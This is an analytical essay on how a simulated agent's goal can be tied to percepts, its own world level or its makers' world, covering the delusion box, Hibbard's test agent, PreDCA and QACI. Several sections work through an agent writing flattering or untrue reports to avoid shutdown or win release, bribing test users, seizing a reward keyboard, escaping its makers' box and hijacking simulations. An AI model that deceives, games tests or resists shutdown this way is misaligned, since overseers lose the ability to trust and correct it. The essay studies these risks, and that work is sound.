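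Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place to use the box, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating with its environment. An agent in World 3 can't hide from people who can read the memory that World 3 is made of, and it usually can't harm them, so it is left with negotiation. If its makers read its reports, it has a reason to write whatever will persuade them to keep it running, whether or not it's true.

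Simulators may not need to threaten an agent often. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes a survival-seeking agent for one step whenever it takes a certain action, and then restores it. Once the agent is sure enough of the pattern, it never tries that action again, so it won't find out if the environment stops punishing the action.

The simulators also have power over an agent that values World 3 diamonds, because they can create or delete those diamonds. They can control whether a percept goal is met more easily, since they only have to supply the pictures.

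Müller's theory would weaken the threat of a shutdown, because the agent could expect its experiences to continue without the simulators' computer. But this holds only for isolated simulations, and bargaining with the agent ends its isolation. Once the simulators' messages are in its history, the agent will expect more by induction, which gives it an ordinary reason to take them seriously.

### One history, several copies

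"My inputs" picks out a single channel only if no other channel carries the same data. Suppose the makers also have a physical robot in World 2 that runs the same program as the agent in World 3, and the two have had identical histories so far. Each has two drills in front of it, A and B. In World 2, drill A will uncover a diamond and drill B plain rock. In World 3, the results are reversed. Each copy must choose a drill, and both will make the same choice.

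The utility function gives a history with a diamond the same score wherever the history occurs, so the choice depends on the probability of seeing a diamond after using each drill. If the agent gives the two copies equal weight, the drills are equally good. If the makers run 99 copies of World 3 and the agent counts copies, drill B has a 99% chance of success. If the agent follows Müller, the number of copies doesn't matter, and it should ask which continuation a universal method of induction would predict from its history.

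With a percept goal, designers therefore don't have to choose which world the utility function refers to, but they still need a rule for weighing worlds when the agent makes predictions. If the rule counts copies, anyone who can run enough of them can decide which drill the agent uses. The designers could instead add up utility over every channel that receives the right pictures, but the agent would then need a model of the outside world to count those channels.

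### The sequence and the register

It also matters whether the agent values a sequence of inputs or the physical register that holds them. The sequence is an abstract series of symbols that could be the same on any hardware, while the register is a particular device, such as a memory chip, that is always located in some world.

Suppose the agent's program runs directly on World 2 hardware. Its camera in World 3 stores each picture on a simulated chip, and the program reads the picture from memory cells in the makers' computer. The chip and the memory cells are both registers, and the makers could change one without changing the other.

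| What the makers do | If the agent values the sequence | If it values the chip in World 3 | If it values the memory cells in World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move everything to a new computer and destroy the old one | No change | No change | It loses the register |
| Pause everything for a year | No change | No change | The cells hold the same picture for an extra year |
| Delete World 3 but keep sending the same pictures | No change | It loses the register | No change |

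World 2 is also a simulation, so its memory cells correspond to other memory cells in World 1. A goal such as "keep the number in this register high" is therefore as ambiguous as "make diamonds".

An agent that values only its sequence of inputs may still seize a device as a means of controlling them. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes two hypotheses that such an agent might hold, both of which place its actions in a very detailed model of the real world. In the first, its reward is whatever number somebody types on a certain keyboard in the model's version of Oxford. In the second, its reward is how satisfied the operators in the model are. If the first is right, the agent should take over the keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent would gain by trying this, to find out which hypothesis is correct. A sufficiently pessimistic agent judges a plan by the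 worst result that any reasonably probable hypothesis predicts. It would leave the keyboard alone, because taking it over would make the operators unhappy and so earn a low reward under the second hypothesis.

### Moving the goal into the learned model

Hibbard proposed model-based utility functions in reply to the delusion box. He wanted a remedy that would work for the many kinds of goal people might give an agent, and he thought the knowledge-seeking agent was too specialised for that. His agent scores its learned model of the environment. If it considers taping a picture of a diamond to its lens, the model predicts that the camera will show a diamond but the number of diamonds will stay the same, so the picture adds nothing to the score. The picture may even do harm, because an agent that can't see is worse at finding diamonds.

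This scheme uses the inputs only as evidence. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call the general version belief-based reward. They note that an agent's beliefs can't contain more information than the history they summarise, so some function of the history can capture anything that a belief-based reward can. Hibbard's goal is thus still a function of the agent's inputs in the mathematical sense. Unlike the diamond-watcher's goal, it scores a picture by its probable cause, so the same picture can be worth something in one history and nothing in another.

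*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) suggests an alternative that keeps the reward signal. The agent treats rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function, and a constraint based on the agent's own beliefs removes the incentive to take over the signal. The designers don't have to list which actions count as wireheading.

Hibbard's reply loses the main advantage of a percept goal because it depends on how the model represents things. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function fitted to the first model will encourage the opposite behaviour under the second, although nothing in the environment has changed. An agent that foresees this may try to stop anyone from improving its model. The designers can prevent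 this resistance by having the agent plan as though its present model will stay in use, but the reward function must still interpret the model correctly.

The reply also requires that the agent can sometimes observe how the task is going. The grid world meets this condition because the agent's view is accurate at first and the stickers can come off. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent diamonds only if they could affect some future observation. Diamonds in World 2 might never affect anything the agent in World 3 can see, in which case its model may not represent them at all.

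Everitt and colleagues also assume that the model is private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This is reasonable for a robot in a locked laboratory, but if the agent is in a simulation, the people running it may be able to read and edit the agent's model.

Hibbard's agent must also be able to tell the environment from the delusion box. Ring and Orseau defined the two as separate, but an agent in World 3 has to work out the difference itself. World 3 is also a program that takes in actions and puts out observations, so if the agent dismisses the picture on its lens because a device produced it, it could dismiss all of World 3, including every diamond in it, for the same reason. To prevent this, its designers would have to specify that World 3 counts as the environment and the picture doesn't.

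## Goals tied to the level the agent is embedded in

Designers can supply the missing specification by giving the agent the goal of making diamonds in the world it acts in, whether or not a computer is running that world. An agent in World 3 with this goal values World 3 diamonds without first needing to find out whether World 3 is simulated.

### Why the discovery leaves the goal alone

As with a percept goal, the probability that World 3 is simulated doesn't affect the agent's choice if each plan would produce the same number of World 3 diamonds either way. The agent could go from thinking a simulation absurd to being certain of it and keep drilling in the same place. It doesn't have to guess whether World 2 contains carbon, or what lies above World 2. Unlike a percept goal, a goal about World 3 diamonds can't be met by taping a picture of diamonds over the lens.

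The agent's concept of diamond must also still apply after the agent discovers that its world is simulated. AIXI-atomic stopped counting local diamonds once its best hypothesis described them as patterns in a computer's memory. *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers, 2003) argues that people who learned they had always lived in a simulation should instead keep most of their everyday beliefs and conclude that tables are made of bits, much as physicists concluded that tables are made of quantum particles. The argument relies on a theory of what words refer to, but designers who want an embedded-level goal can stipulate that carbon made of bits is carbon.

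### The paranoid paperclip maximiser

In a short story on an online forum, a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible has escaped from its makers' computers. It has noticed from its own code that its makers like testing it and putting boxes inside boxes, so it suspects that the apparently real world is another box. Because they may switch it off if it fails a test, it decides not to kill anyone, and even to save human lives in secret, until it knows where it is.

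One reader asked why the machine would care more about paperclips in some unknown other reality than about those in its own, when the machine had no particular reason to expect its choices to have any specific effect there. Another found it very hard to imagine a training method that would make an agent care more about a hypothetical outside reality than about the feedback loops that created the agent. A more sympathetic reader pointed out that some people do care a little about "basement reality", but had never heard of anyone changing their life plans because of it.

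Even if the machine valued only paperclips at its own level, it would have reason to think about its makers, since they could stop it from making any. It also hopes to fill base reality with paperclips eventually, a hope that the first reader found unmotivated. If its designers had tied its goal to the level it is embedded in, it would not have this hope, but it would still fear that its makers might stop it.

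A rival proposal in the thread is to maximise paperclips in the outermost reality that the agent can perceive or influence. The commenter who suggested it admitted that it doesn't settle how to divide effort between making paperclips now and looking for outer realities. It would also let the goal shift from one world to another. Once the makers started reading the World 3 agent's reports, the agent would be influencing World 2, and its World 3 diamonds would stop counting.

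Another commenter imagined the machine reasoning from its definition of a paperclip, which requires at least 90% iron. The machine reasons that physics outside the box is probably different, so there may be no iron there, and it may as well assume that it is already in base reality. An agent that reasons this way acts much like one with an embedded-level goal, but only while it believes that physics outside is different. The makers of a simulation often have reason to model it on their own world, and an agent that knew this would have to reconsider that belief.

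### Hibbard's test agent

In *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012), Hibbard proposed a practical use for a goal of this kind, and he developed the idea in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted people to be able to see what a powerful AI design would do before they let it act.

1. A learning agent builds a model of the real world. Hibbard doesn't let it act, so many separate AIs of about human ability, which he assumes to be safe, interact with people while it watches.
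2. The system uses the model as a simulated environment. Each real observation and action has exactly one simulated counterpart, and the people in the simulation are parts of the model.
3. The design under test acts in this environment until a fixed end time. Its utility function covers histories of the simulated environment, and the real world plays no role in it.
4. Because the model involves chance, the system runs the simulation several times and records the results.
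5. When the runs are over, people explore the recordings on a zoomable map and compute statistics, such as the health and wealth of the simulated population.

Hibbard doesn't expect accurate forecasts. The recordings would show the kind of future that the design steers towards.

An agent with a good model of the real world might know that people have built a test system, and could work out that it is inside one. If its goal concerned the real world, it might then use its behaviour in the simulation to manipulate the people who watch the recordings. Hibbard defines the agent's utility over the simulation to remove this motive. He says a human in the same position would want to get out because human motives concern the real world. The test agent would no more want to escape into our world than we want to escape into a simulation of it, and it wouldn't behave well just to be let out.

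The agent could still find the real world useful. Hibbard's remaining worry is that it might bribe the users by offering to work for them in the real world if they alter the simulation in its favour. It could speak or write the offer inside the simulation, where they would come across it. An agent that values World 3 diamonds would gain a lot from this trade, because its makers could add a trillion of them with one command.

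His main defence is to finish the simulation before anyone looks at it. In the 2012 version he also requires that

u′(h′) = 0 whenever |h′| > T,

where u′ is the test agent's utility function, |h′| is the length of the simulated history and T is the end time. By the time a user reads the offer, nothing the user does can raise the agent's score. Hibbard notes that simulations running at the same time might still affect one another through their users, and he doesn't claim to have resolved these issues completely. He thinks the users are the greatest risk, since they may be tempted to put the agent to work for themselves without any offer from it.

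The end time also distorts the test, because an agent near the end has little reason to prepare for the future. Hibbard would therefore run the simulation past the period that interests the designers. The extra time needed depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose γ is 0.99 and utility is the same at every step. With n steps left, the agent ignores a share γⁿ of the future value that an agent without an end time would count. That share is 37% with 100 steps left, and it is below 1% only when at least 459 steps remain.

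Step 3 has a further difficulty. Hibbard writes the simulated histories with a prime, but the agent can't use this mark to find diamonds. In his reply to the delusion box, he recommended utility functions that match a specification to something in the agent's learned model. The test agent's model may describe the real world as well as the simulated one, since otherwise the agent could not think of offering a bribe. A specification of diamond might then match real diamonds, which would give the agent the interest in the outside world that Hibbard meant to exclude. To prevent this, the designers need a definition of "the simulated environment" that the agent can apply to its own model.

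### Where causal contact stops

When the agent moves its arm in World 3, voltages change in a computer in World 2, and something changes in a computer in World 1. The diamond in the agent's hand is also a pattern in the World 2 computer's memory, although there may be no precise set of bits that is the diamond, as Chalmers says of simulated objects generally. The agent therefore affects all three worlds, and the definition of the embedded level picks out a single world only because it requires the agent to interact with that world's objects "directly".

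A strict reading of "directly" ties the goal to the light that enters the camera or to a picture taped over the lens, which is too early. The rule has to tie the goal to something beyond the picture but before the computer.

Designers might tie the agent's goal to the smallest self-contained model that predicts its percepts whatever it does. A model containing only the lens and the picture fails when the agent peels the picture off. A model of World 3 still works, and adding World 2's processors would make it longer without improving its predictions. The rule therefore selects World 3, as long as no information enters from outside. If the makers write messages in World 3's sky, the smallest adequate model has to include the makers, and the goal will then also refer to part of World 2.

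Nested software shows why the rule shouldn't depend on which machine runs the agent. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer, and a hypervisor is a program that runs virtual machines. *The Turtles Project* (Ben-Yehuda, Day et al., 2010) describes how to run one hypervisor inside another on Intel processors. The outer hypervisor is L0, the inner one is L1, and the virtual machine that L1 creates is L2. These processors support only one layer of hypervisor, so when L1 tries to start L2, control passes to L0. L0 translates L1's specification for L2, including its memory addresses, into a form that works on the physical hardware, and then starts L2 itself. L0 therefore runs both L1 and L2 as its own virtual machines, although from inside L1, it appears that L1 is running L2.

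The same could happen with worlds. People in World 1 might notice that a computer in World 2 is simulating World 3 and, to save effort, run World 3 directly on their own hardware and pass the results to World 2. A goal that referred to "the world one level below the computer that runs me" would then refer to World 2, while a goal that referred to the world that responds to the agent's camera and arm would still refer to World 3.

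An agent can be in contact with more than one level at once. To improve speed, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues give L2 direct access to physical devices, bypassing the hypervisors in between. Similarly, an agent might have an arm in World 3 and a text connection to people in World 2, and so act in both. Its designers would have to list which devices count when determining the level it is embedded in.

An easier case is an agent with a simulated body and a mind outside the simulation, such as one whose program runs in World 2 while its camera and arm are in World 3. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) treats the place where a program runs as separate from the environment it interacts with, and finds no important difference between running an agent on a computer and running it inside a simulation on that computer. Chalmers takes a similar view of people. If a brain sits in a dark laboratory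 while its simulated body walks in the sun, he thinks the person is right to believe that it is sunny, because in his view the answer depends on what the mind is connected to through perception and action. His later terms, given in a Nautilus interview, are "bio-sim" for someone with a body outside the simulation and "pure sim" for someone who exists entirely inside it. By the test of perception and action, World 3 is the embedded level for both.

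The outside mind has other links to World 2. Its thinking warms the room, and it may think more slowly if its processor overheats. These links don't matter if only the listed camera and arm count. But if anything the agent can control counts as an actuator, an agent that learns to send signals by varying its power consumption gains an actuator in World 2, and with it a second embedded level.

Stating the goal in terms of "the real world" would not settle which level it refers to either. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* uses that term for whatever domain the agents care about. This convention is sensible for describing an agent that already has a goal, but using it to define the goal would be circular, because the goal determines what the agent cares about.

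No rule could pick out a single level if a universe contained a computer that simulated that same universe, including the computer. In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) proves that this is possible, assuming that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can reproduce the universe's dynamics and that the universe can run any Turing machine. Wolpert considers it meaningless to ask which of the resulting instances is really you. This wouldn't be a problem for a diamond maker, because every instance takes the same action and gets the same result, so its plans have the same ranking whichever instance counts. Copies cause problems when they share percepts but have different surroundings, like the two copies with drills in World 2 and World 3.

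### A goal that follows the agent

An agent may also change levels. Chalmers, quoted in Mind Matters' *Philosopher* (2022), says that Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, stops living in a simulation when he leaves it because his senses then respond to the world outside. If Neo's goal were to have diamonds "wherever I am now", leaving would change which diamonds counted.

Let ℓ(t) be the level that contains the agent's camera and arm at time t, and D(ℓ, T) the number of diamonds at level ℓ at the end of the project. A goal that follows the agent has the utility function

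U = D(ℓ(T), T),

while one that stays with the starting level has

U = D(ℓ(0), T).

Suppose the project lasts 100 days and the agent can mine 1,000 diamonds a day in World 3. It could instead spend ten days building a computer, simulate a World 4 in which one command makes a trillion diamonds, and connect its camera and arm to World 4.

| Plan | Score if the goal follows the agent | Score if the goal stays with World 3 |
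|---|---|---|
| Mine in World 3 for 100 days | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Build World 4, move in and fill it | 1,000,000,000,000 | 0 |

If the goal refers to whichever level the agent is in, the agent moves into World 4 and leaves its makers with no diamonds even in World 3. Hibbard's defence against the delusion box doesn't help, because World 4 really does contain diamonds as the goal defines them, so the agent isn't deceiving itself. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) notes that each simulated level must have less computing power than the level above it. This limit won't deter the agent, since World 4 needs only enough detail to satisfy the definition of diamond.

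The table assumes that "now" refers to when the diamonds are counted. It could instead refer to when the agent makes its decision. The agent in World 3 would then judge every plan by the diamonds in World 3 and would refuse to move. But it would also foresee that if anyone moved it, its later self would pursue diamonds in a different world. It would therefore want to replace "wherever I am now" with "World 3" while it still could.

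Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, describes the same instability in *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post about agents that care especially about themselves. One of his designs begins by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. He argues that such an AI would see that it could best serve its current values by turning itself into an agent with a fixed copy of them. A reader of the post compares a reference to oneself with a file offset, a number that locates data within a computer's storage. If you copy the number to a computer with different files, it locates different data, but if you move the whole computer, it still works. Similarly, if an agent moves and the world it cared about stays behind, "wherever I am now" refers to a different world.

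The conflict is clearer when the agent is copied. In another comment on the post, an egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. The egoist wants that copy to choose the two units, but after the copying, it takes the one for itself. Suppose the makers are about to copy the World 3 agent into a robot in World 2, and the copy in World 3 can either make one diamond there or send out a design that yields two in World 2. An agent that expects to continue as both copies would want the design sent, but the copy in World 3 would make the one diamond instead. The agent therefore has a reason to change its goal before it is copied.

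### Fixing the level at switch-on

The designers can tie the goal in advance to the level that contains the agent's camera and arm when they switch it on, as such an agent would do for itself. The agent then gains nothing by moving to World 4.

The agent still has to recognise its starting level later. A description of the scenery may not be enough, because Hibbard's simulated world starts as a model of the real one and would fit the same description. "The world that caused my first percept" is more precise, provided the agent keeps a reliable record of that percept. If the designers train the agent in a thousand short simulations, they also have to specify whether its starting level remains the first simulation or changes with each run.

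Human thought seems to work a little like this. Chalmers imagines that someone hooked him up to a simulation yesterday and that he now believes he is in a casino in Las Vegas. He says the belief is false because his conception of reality is anchored to the world in which he has lived most of his life. On that account, a long enough stay in the simulation might presumably shift the anchor, whereas the level an agent's goal refers to never changes if it is fixed at switch-on.

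This permanence becomes a problem if the makers like what they see in the test and connect the agent to a robot in World 2. The agent will still value World 3 diamonds and will treat World 2 as a place from which to run World 3. It has reason to guard the computer, add memory to it and fill the simulation with diamonds, and it now has a robot arm in the same room. The makers have removed the confinement that made the test safe, although the agent's goal still makes confinement necessary.

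Hibbard's end time would prevent this, because every outcome after time T has a utility of zero. An agent moved out after T would have no reason to guard the computer or do anything else. Either way, the makers need to write a new goal about World 2 before they can use the design. They could still learn about side effects from the test, since the simulated world has a counterpart for everything in the agent's real observations. But the test could not show whether an agent with the new goal would behave well in a simulation just to be let out, because the agent they tested had no such motive.

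A goal that follows the agent would need no rewriting, but it would make the test less trustworthy. If the agent expects to make more diamonds in World 2 than in World 3, it has a reason to show its makers whatever will get it transferred. The makers could have the goal follow only moves they authorise. The agent would then gain nothing by moving into a World 4 of its own, but it would gain a lot by persuading them to transfer it to another world where diamonds are easy to make.

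### Whoever can switch the level off

An agent that values only World 3 still depends on World 2. Suppose it wants to make as many diamonds as possible in World 3 and makes 1,000 a day, but at the end of each day there is a 1% chance that its makers in World 2 switch World 3 off. It can expect to work for 100 days and make 100,000 diamonds. If it could halve the risk by spending a tenth of its time on reports that please the makers, it could expect to work for 200 days at 900 diamonds a day and make 180,000. It would therefore write the reports, even though its goal doesn't refer to World 2.

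Some kinds of interference would not matter to the agent. The paper on the consequences of living in a simulation notes that a uniform slowdown has no effect on the inhabitants, who can only compare speeds within their own world. Running World 3 at half speed would not harm the agent's goal unless the computer had a limited life, in which case World 3 would get only half as many days.

If the inhabitants of World 1 add a separate 1% daily risk that the agent can't influence, the agent can expect to make about 50,000 diamonds without the reports and about 60,000 with them, so the benefit of pleasing the makers falls from 80% to 20%. An agent with an embedded-level goal therefore doesn't have to guess what diamonds are worth in higher worlds, but it still has to guess how many higher worlds there are and what the people in them might do.

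Such guesses can have very little to support them. The paperclip machine assumes that its makers wouldn't want it to kill them and would therefore watch how it treats simulated humans. It then argues that failing to prevent a death is hardly different from killing, so it should save lives as well. One reader objected that only the makers' opinion matters to the machine, and that humans see a huge difference between killing and failing to prevent a death. Another doubted that the makers would care, since they seemed content to simulate a great deal of suffering. If the agent has no idea which behaviour its simulators prefer, it has no reason to change its behaviour on their account.

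Hibbard's rule that nobody looks until the simulation is over also helps here. If the makers can't see what the agent does during the run, it can't affect their decision to stop, so it may as well mine. But the rule binds only the people who agree to it. In the system that Ben-Yehuda and colleagues built, L0 can interrupt L2, handle the interruption and resume L2 without L1 detecting it. People in World 1 could likewise watch, pause or alter World 3 while the makers in World 2 followed the rule. An agent that suspected this would again have a reason to act in ways meant to influence observers, including ones its makers didn't know about.

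## Goals tied to the makers' world

The makers live in World 2, and they presumably started the project because they wanted diamonds there. An agent that values only World 3 diamonds can achieve its goal completely and leave the makers with none. If they tie its goal to World 2 instead, making diamonds inside a World 3 test does not satisfy it.

Tying an agent's goal to its makers' world suits the way people build agents. The makers can train the agent in a thousand short simulations and then connect it to a robot in their laboratory without writing a new goal, because the goal refers to their world throughout. The agent gains nothing by building a World 4 and moving into it, and once it is in the robot, it has no reason to guard the computer that runs World 3.

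The drawback is that the agent has a reason to influence how its makers judge it. Suppose it is 99% sure that it is in a World 3 test and gives a 1% chance to being in a robot in World 2. It could mine 1,000 diamonds, but they count only in the 1% case, so mining is worth an expected 10 diamonds. A flattering report might make the makers 5 percentage points more likely to release it, and a released agent could make a million diamonds. The report is therefore worth an expected 0.99 × 0.05 × 1,000,000, or 49,500 diamonds. Hibbard gave his test agent a goal about the simulation to remove this motive. His rule that nobody looks until the run is over wouldn't help here, because the agent cares about what the makers do afterwards.

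If nothing the agent did in World 3 could affect World 2, it would choose as though it were certainly in the robot, since its choice would matter only in that case. The test would then show the makers how the agent would behave after release. But the makers run tests to act on the results, and an agent that knows this can use the test to influence World 2.

### Finding the makers by description or by cause

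The agent has to find World 2 in its own model before it can value anything there. Its designers could describe World 2 by its laws of physics, a star map or the text of an encyclopaedia, and have the agent look for a world that fits. But the makers may have modelled World 3 on World 2, and someone may have modelled World 2 on World 1, so all three worlds might fit. A more detailed description helps only where a simulation simplifies the world it was modelled on. World 2 does differ from World 3 in containing the computer that runs World 3, but that is already a claim about causes.

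The designers could instead define the makers as whoever caused something the agent has, such as its code or its keyboard input. An early set of guidelines for AI design took this approach under the name "causal validity semantics". *SIAI critique*, a response to the guidelines, quotes them as requiring an AI to model the causal process that led to its creation. A 2002 mailing-list message, *Re: QUES: CFAI +*, illustrates the idea with a conversation between a programmer and an AI called Aileen. The programmer describes cases where someone builds an AI's goal system wrongly and is horrified by the result. Aileen is supposed to treat the horror as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that something other than the programmers' real intentions shaped the design.

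An agent built this way treats its code as evidence of what its makers were trying to do. If the code only mentions "diamonds", the agent can investigate how the word got there and find that people in World 2 typed it because they wanted stones in World 2. *SIAI critique* uses the guideline as an example in arguing that intelligence requires learning from experience as well as Bayesian reasoning. Learning matters to the anchor because an agent can trace its makers only as well as it has learned to model them.

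The agent also has to know where to stop when tracing the causes of the typing. The programmers' upbringing and the evolution of their species contributed to it, and a computer in World 1 calculates every key press. In a 2023 dialogue about an alignment plan called QACI, Leake recalls wondering how an AI that looked for its user could avoid settling on a nearby fly or on evolution.

The question arose from PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), a proposal by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy. An AI that follows PreDCA looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing, and filters them until only the human user is left. It then infers the user's values from their earlier behaviour. The people in World 1 are also precursors of the World 3 agent, because they could have switched World 2 off before anyone wrote the agent's code. Under PreDCA, the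 AI discards any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. If the people in World 1 are not human, the agent will discard the true hypothesis and may plan as though World 2 were unsimulated. This mistake would usually do little harm to a goal about World 2. If the people in World 1 are human, the agent needs a further test, such as which precursor is closest to it in the causal chain.

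### Making a person part of the goal

An agent that knows which world its makers live in still needs to know what they want there. Designers can give it a procedure for working that out, an approach that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a simple version, in which the utility of a world is how good the author would judge it after an idealised process of reflection.

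Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned this into a precise definition. It starts with brain-imaging data from one person and searches for a model, H, that explains the data. It then places H in a hypothetical environment with a computer of unlimited power, which H can use to create a pleasant place to work, a community of colleagues and simulations of whole worlds. In the end the process outputs a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. The AI only has to make good guesses about the output, without running the process, just as we can guess that H would disapprove of torture. Christiano believed this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution.

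On its face, this goal isn't about the makers' world. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, the LessWrong thread where Christiano announced the proposal, one reader described the AI as caring only about the computation that H and T define. The people inside that computation care about our world but can't act on it, while the AI can. The reader compared the hoped-for result to a trade, in which the AI improves our world and those people make the number high.

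The trade works only if H keeps caring about the world where the brain scan took place. The same reader worried that if people's true values are largely selfish, H would direct the AI to benefit the simulated people instead of the biological ones. Christiano said in the thread that if he found himself in a clearly hypothetical situation, his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change. A similar worry comes up in Leake's dialogue, about a person who realises that they exist only in an AI's hypothesis. One character replies that such a person should try to steer the parent world, because it is generally "realer". A maker in World 2 who accepted this advice and came to believe that World 1 existed would presumably ask for diamonds in World 1.

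Another objection in the thread was that an exact definition can still be useless to the AI. Suppose the designers replace the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data but is practically impossible to reverse, and add a step that recovers the data by trying every possibility. The goal is the same, but the AI can no longer infer from the definition that H dislikes torture. Christiano answered that an AI could ask people or borrow their understanding of one another. The reader doubted this would work, since nobody knows how to express "torture" formally either.

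*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes the broader complaint that indirect approaches only postpone the problem. Postponing the choice of level could be an advantage, because the person who eventually decides will remember living in World 2.

### When a richer agent simulates the person

A few months earlier, Christiano (2011) had described a more serious problem in *Hazards for formal specifications*. Definitions like his usually look for the shortest program that reproduces a person's recorded behaviour, but that program might not be a model of the person. A direct description of a brain could be enormous, while a universe with simple laws might need only a short program, plus some bits to indicate where in that universe the person is. The definition would then specify a universe and a location in it, and its output would be whatever appeared at that location.

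Somebody else might control the result of an experiment meant to define a person's values. In Christiano's example, an agent with far greater resources simulates the person and the experiment, so it can find out in advance what the person will say. If it can also alter the person's surroundings, it can choose the result without the person noticing. Christiano added that some agents might work out that others were trying to predict them, and change their behaviour to influence whoever was relying on the prediction. He thought changes to the measure of simplicity might solve some of these problems but not all.

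In the three-world stack, the people in World 1 are the richer agent. They can run World 2, watch the makers scan a colleague's brain, and change what the colleague reads or remembers. If they did this, the definition would still pick out a person in World 2, but the people in World 1 would have chosen that person's answer.

Later writers developed the warning into a general objection to predictors that favour short programs. In *Some problems with making induction benign*, people ask such a predictor what a human in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains why the prediction might come from agents in a simulated universe instead. A short program can simulate a universe in which intelligent agents live, as in Yudkowsky's example of a civilisation that forecasts AIXI's percepts. The program also has to specify an output channel, such as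 one cell of the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. If the agents work out which cell someone is reading, they can reproduce the known data and then change the bits that matter.

Another attack would use threats instead of altering the person's surroundings. In 2013, *an argument against indirect normativity* reported an objection that Christiano agreed was serious, but left out the details because they involved threats from hypothetical AIs. One reader replied that blackmail could let a distant attacker take over any AI with certain decision rules, whether or not its goal was indirect. Another thought the people inside the definition could protect themselves by refusing to bargain until they understood how to do it well, though this defence relies on their recognising threats.

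### Searching every computable universe for a file

If the shortest account of a person leads through an account of the person's universe, a designer could make the search for that universe part of the goal. QACI, which stands for question-answer counterfactual interval, does this by looking for files. A long random file is much easier to define exactly than a person is, and is unlikely to occur anywhere else by chance. Leake and Persson, of the alignment organisation Orthogonal, published the mathematics in 2023. The plan requires the makers to do the following in their own world:

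1. They save a first observation file. It might contain an explanation of QACI, the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia, other large parts of the internet and a language model.
2. They generate a random question file and read it immediately. If it had contained a question, someone would have spent about a week on an answer and saved it with a digital signature.
3. They save a second observation file, with newer material.
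4. They launch the AI, which outputs a single action, such as a command for a computer to run, and then stops.

The AI's goal is to choose the action that scores highest on the scoring function the person would have written if the question file had asked for one. Nobody has to actually ask the question. The person's answer can also call for further rounds, each starting from the output of an earlier round, so the process can draw on far more than a week of thought.

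The definition begins with every computable universe. Each hypothesis α is a starting state for a universal quantum computer, an abstract machine that can run any quantum program. Simpler starting states get more weight, and at least one starting state produces our physics. Within a universe, later moments get less weight, but the weight falls only as 1/n², where n is the number of computing steps. Leake rejects weights that shrink exponentially because they would make later moments too unlikely to matter.

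Next, the definition has to find a file in a universe that might store it in any way at all. It considers pairs of programs, f and g. The first program splits a state of the world, ω, into the file b and a record τ of everything else:

f(ω) = (b, τ).

The second program, g, rebuilds the world with a different file b′ of the same length. The first program, f, must find b′ when applied to g(b′, τ). This rules out an f that stores a copy of the original file and outputs it regardless of the world. Shorter and faster pairs get more weight, as do pairs whose altered worlds share most of their past with the actual one. Without the preference for a shared past, "if the file had been different" might refer to a world with a different history and different people.

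The searches for the files all share some information, ξ, which might describe how to read a laptop's memory given the laws of physics. Each search then only needs to add a date and a range of memory. This encourages the AI to look for the question and the answer in the same kind of place.

Leaving out some technical terms, the total score of an action a is

S(a) = Σ w(α) × w(ξ) × L₁ × L₂ × L_q × s(a),

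summed over all the hypotheses. Here w(α) and w(ξ) are the simplicity weights, and L₁, L₂ and L_q measure how easily the search finds the two observation files and the question file. The last term, s(a), is the score that the person's hypothetical answer would give the action. Answers that are hard to find don't count against a hypothesis, because the definition rescales their weights once it has located the question.

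In this construction, the makers' world is where the AI finds the people whose opinion counts. Leake says the AI doesn't have to know that the mathematics describes the world it is in. If the makers want diamonds in World 2, their scoring function has to favour actions that produce diamonds there.

### Forged files and hijacked simulations

Several parts of QACI are meant to stop the AI from finding the wrong file. The observation files help identify the right universe, and the question file has to come before the second observation file. That puts the question before the AI's launch, so the AI can't manipulate the person who would have answered it. The test for this order, which Leake admits is a bit hacky, requires the second observation to lie in the question's future more than the question lies in the second observation's future.

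After the launch, an AI or an alien civilisation might fill the universe with false answers. QACI therefore takes only the nearest match in time for each way of reading a file. A person's answer will appear about a week after the question, and Leake hopes this is sooner than any forgery. The signature makes an answer hard to forge or to confuse with other data. Leake and Persson want a signature that the makers can compute but the AI cannot, perhaps because it needs a quantum computer and the AI has only a classical one.

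Leake distinguishes accidental errors from deliberate ones. An accidental match could occur in random noise somewhere, but Leake hopes such matches give no consistent advice and have little effect on the average. Hostile agents, however, could give consistent advice. Leake expects most of them to be alien superintelligences or AIs from Earth, and hopes that the people answering the questions will find a decision theory that removes the danger. A bargaining rule designed to resist threats could also replace the simple average in calculating the score. Someone might also launch a dangerous AI during the hypothetical week, before the person has finished the answer.

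Leake asks physicists whether aliens could use the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics to forge any file. If the aliens generate n random bits with a quantum device, every possible n-bit file appears in some branch of their universe, each with a share of 2^(−n). If the makers also generated their question file with a quantum device, it has the same share of the makers' universe. The file's length then gives the makers no advantage over the aliens, so they have to rely on the observation files, which record a history that random bits would be very unlikely to reproduce.

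Leake and Persson also mention "hijacked sims", simulations whose operators have arranged for the search to find their files. They considered having QACI return a utility function over worlds, hoping the AI would then ignore hijacked sims because it could steer little of the future from inside one. They couldn't see how to make this work or whether it would help much.

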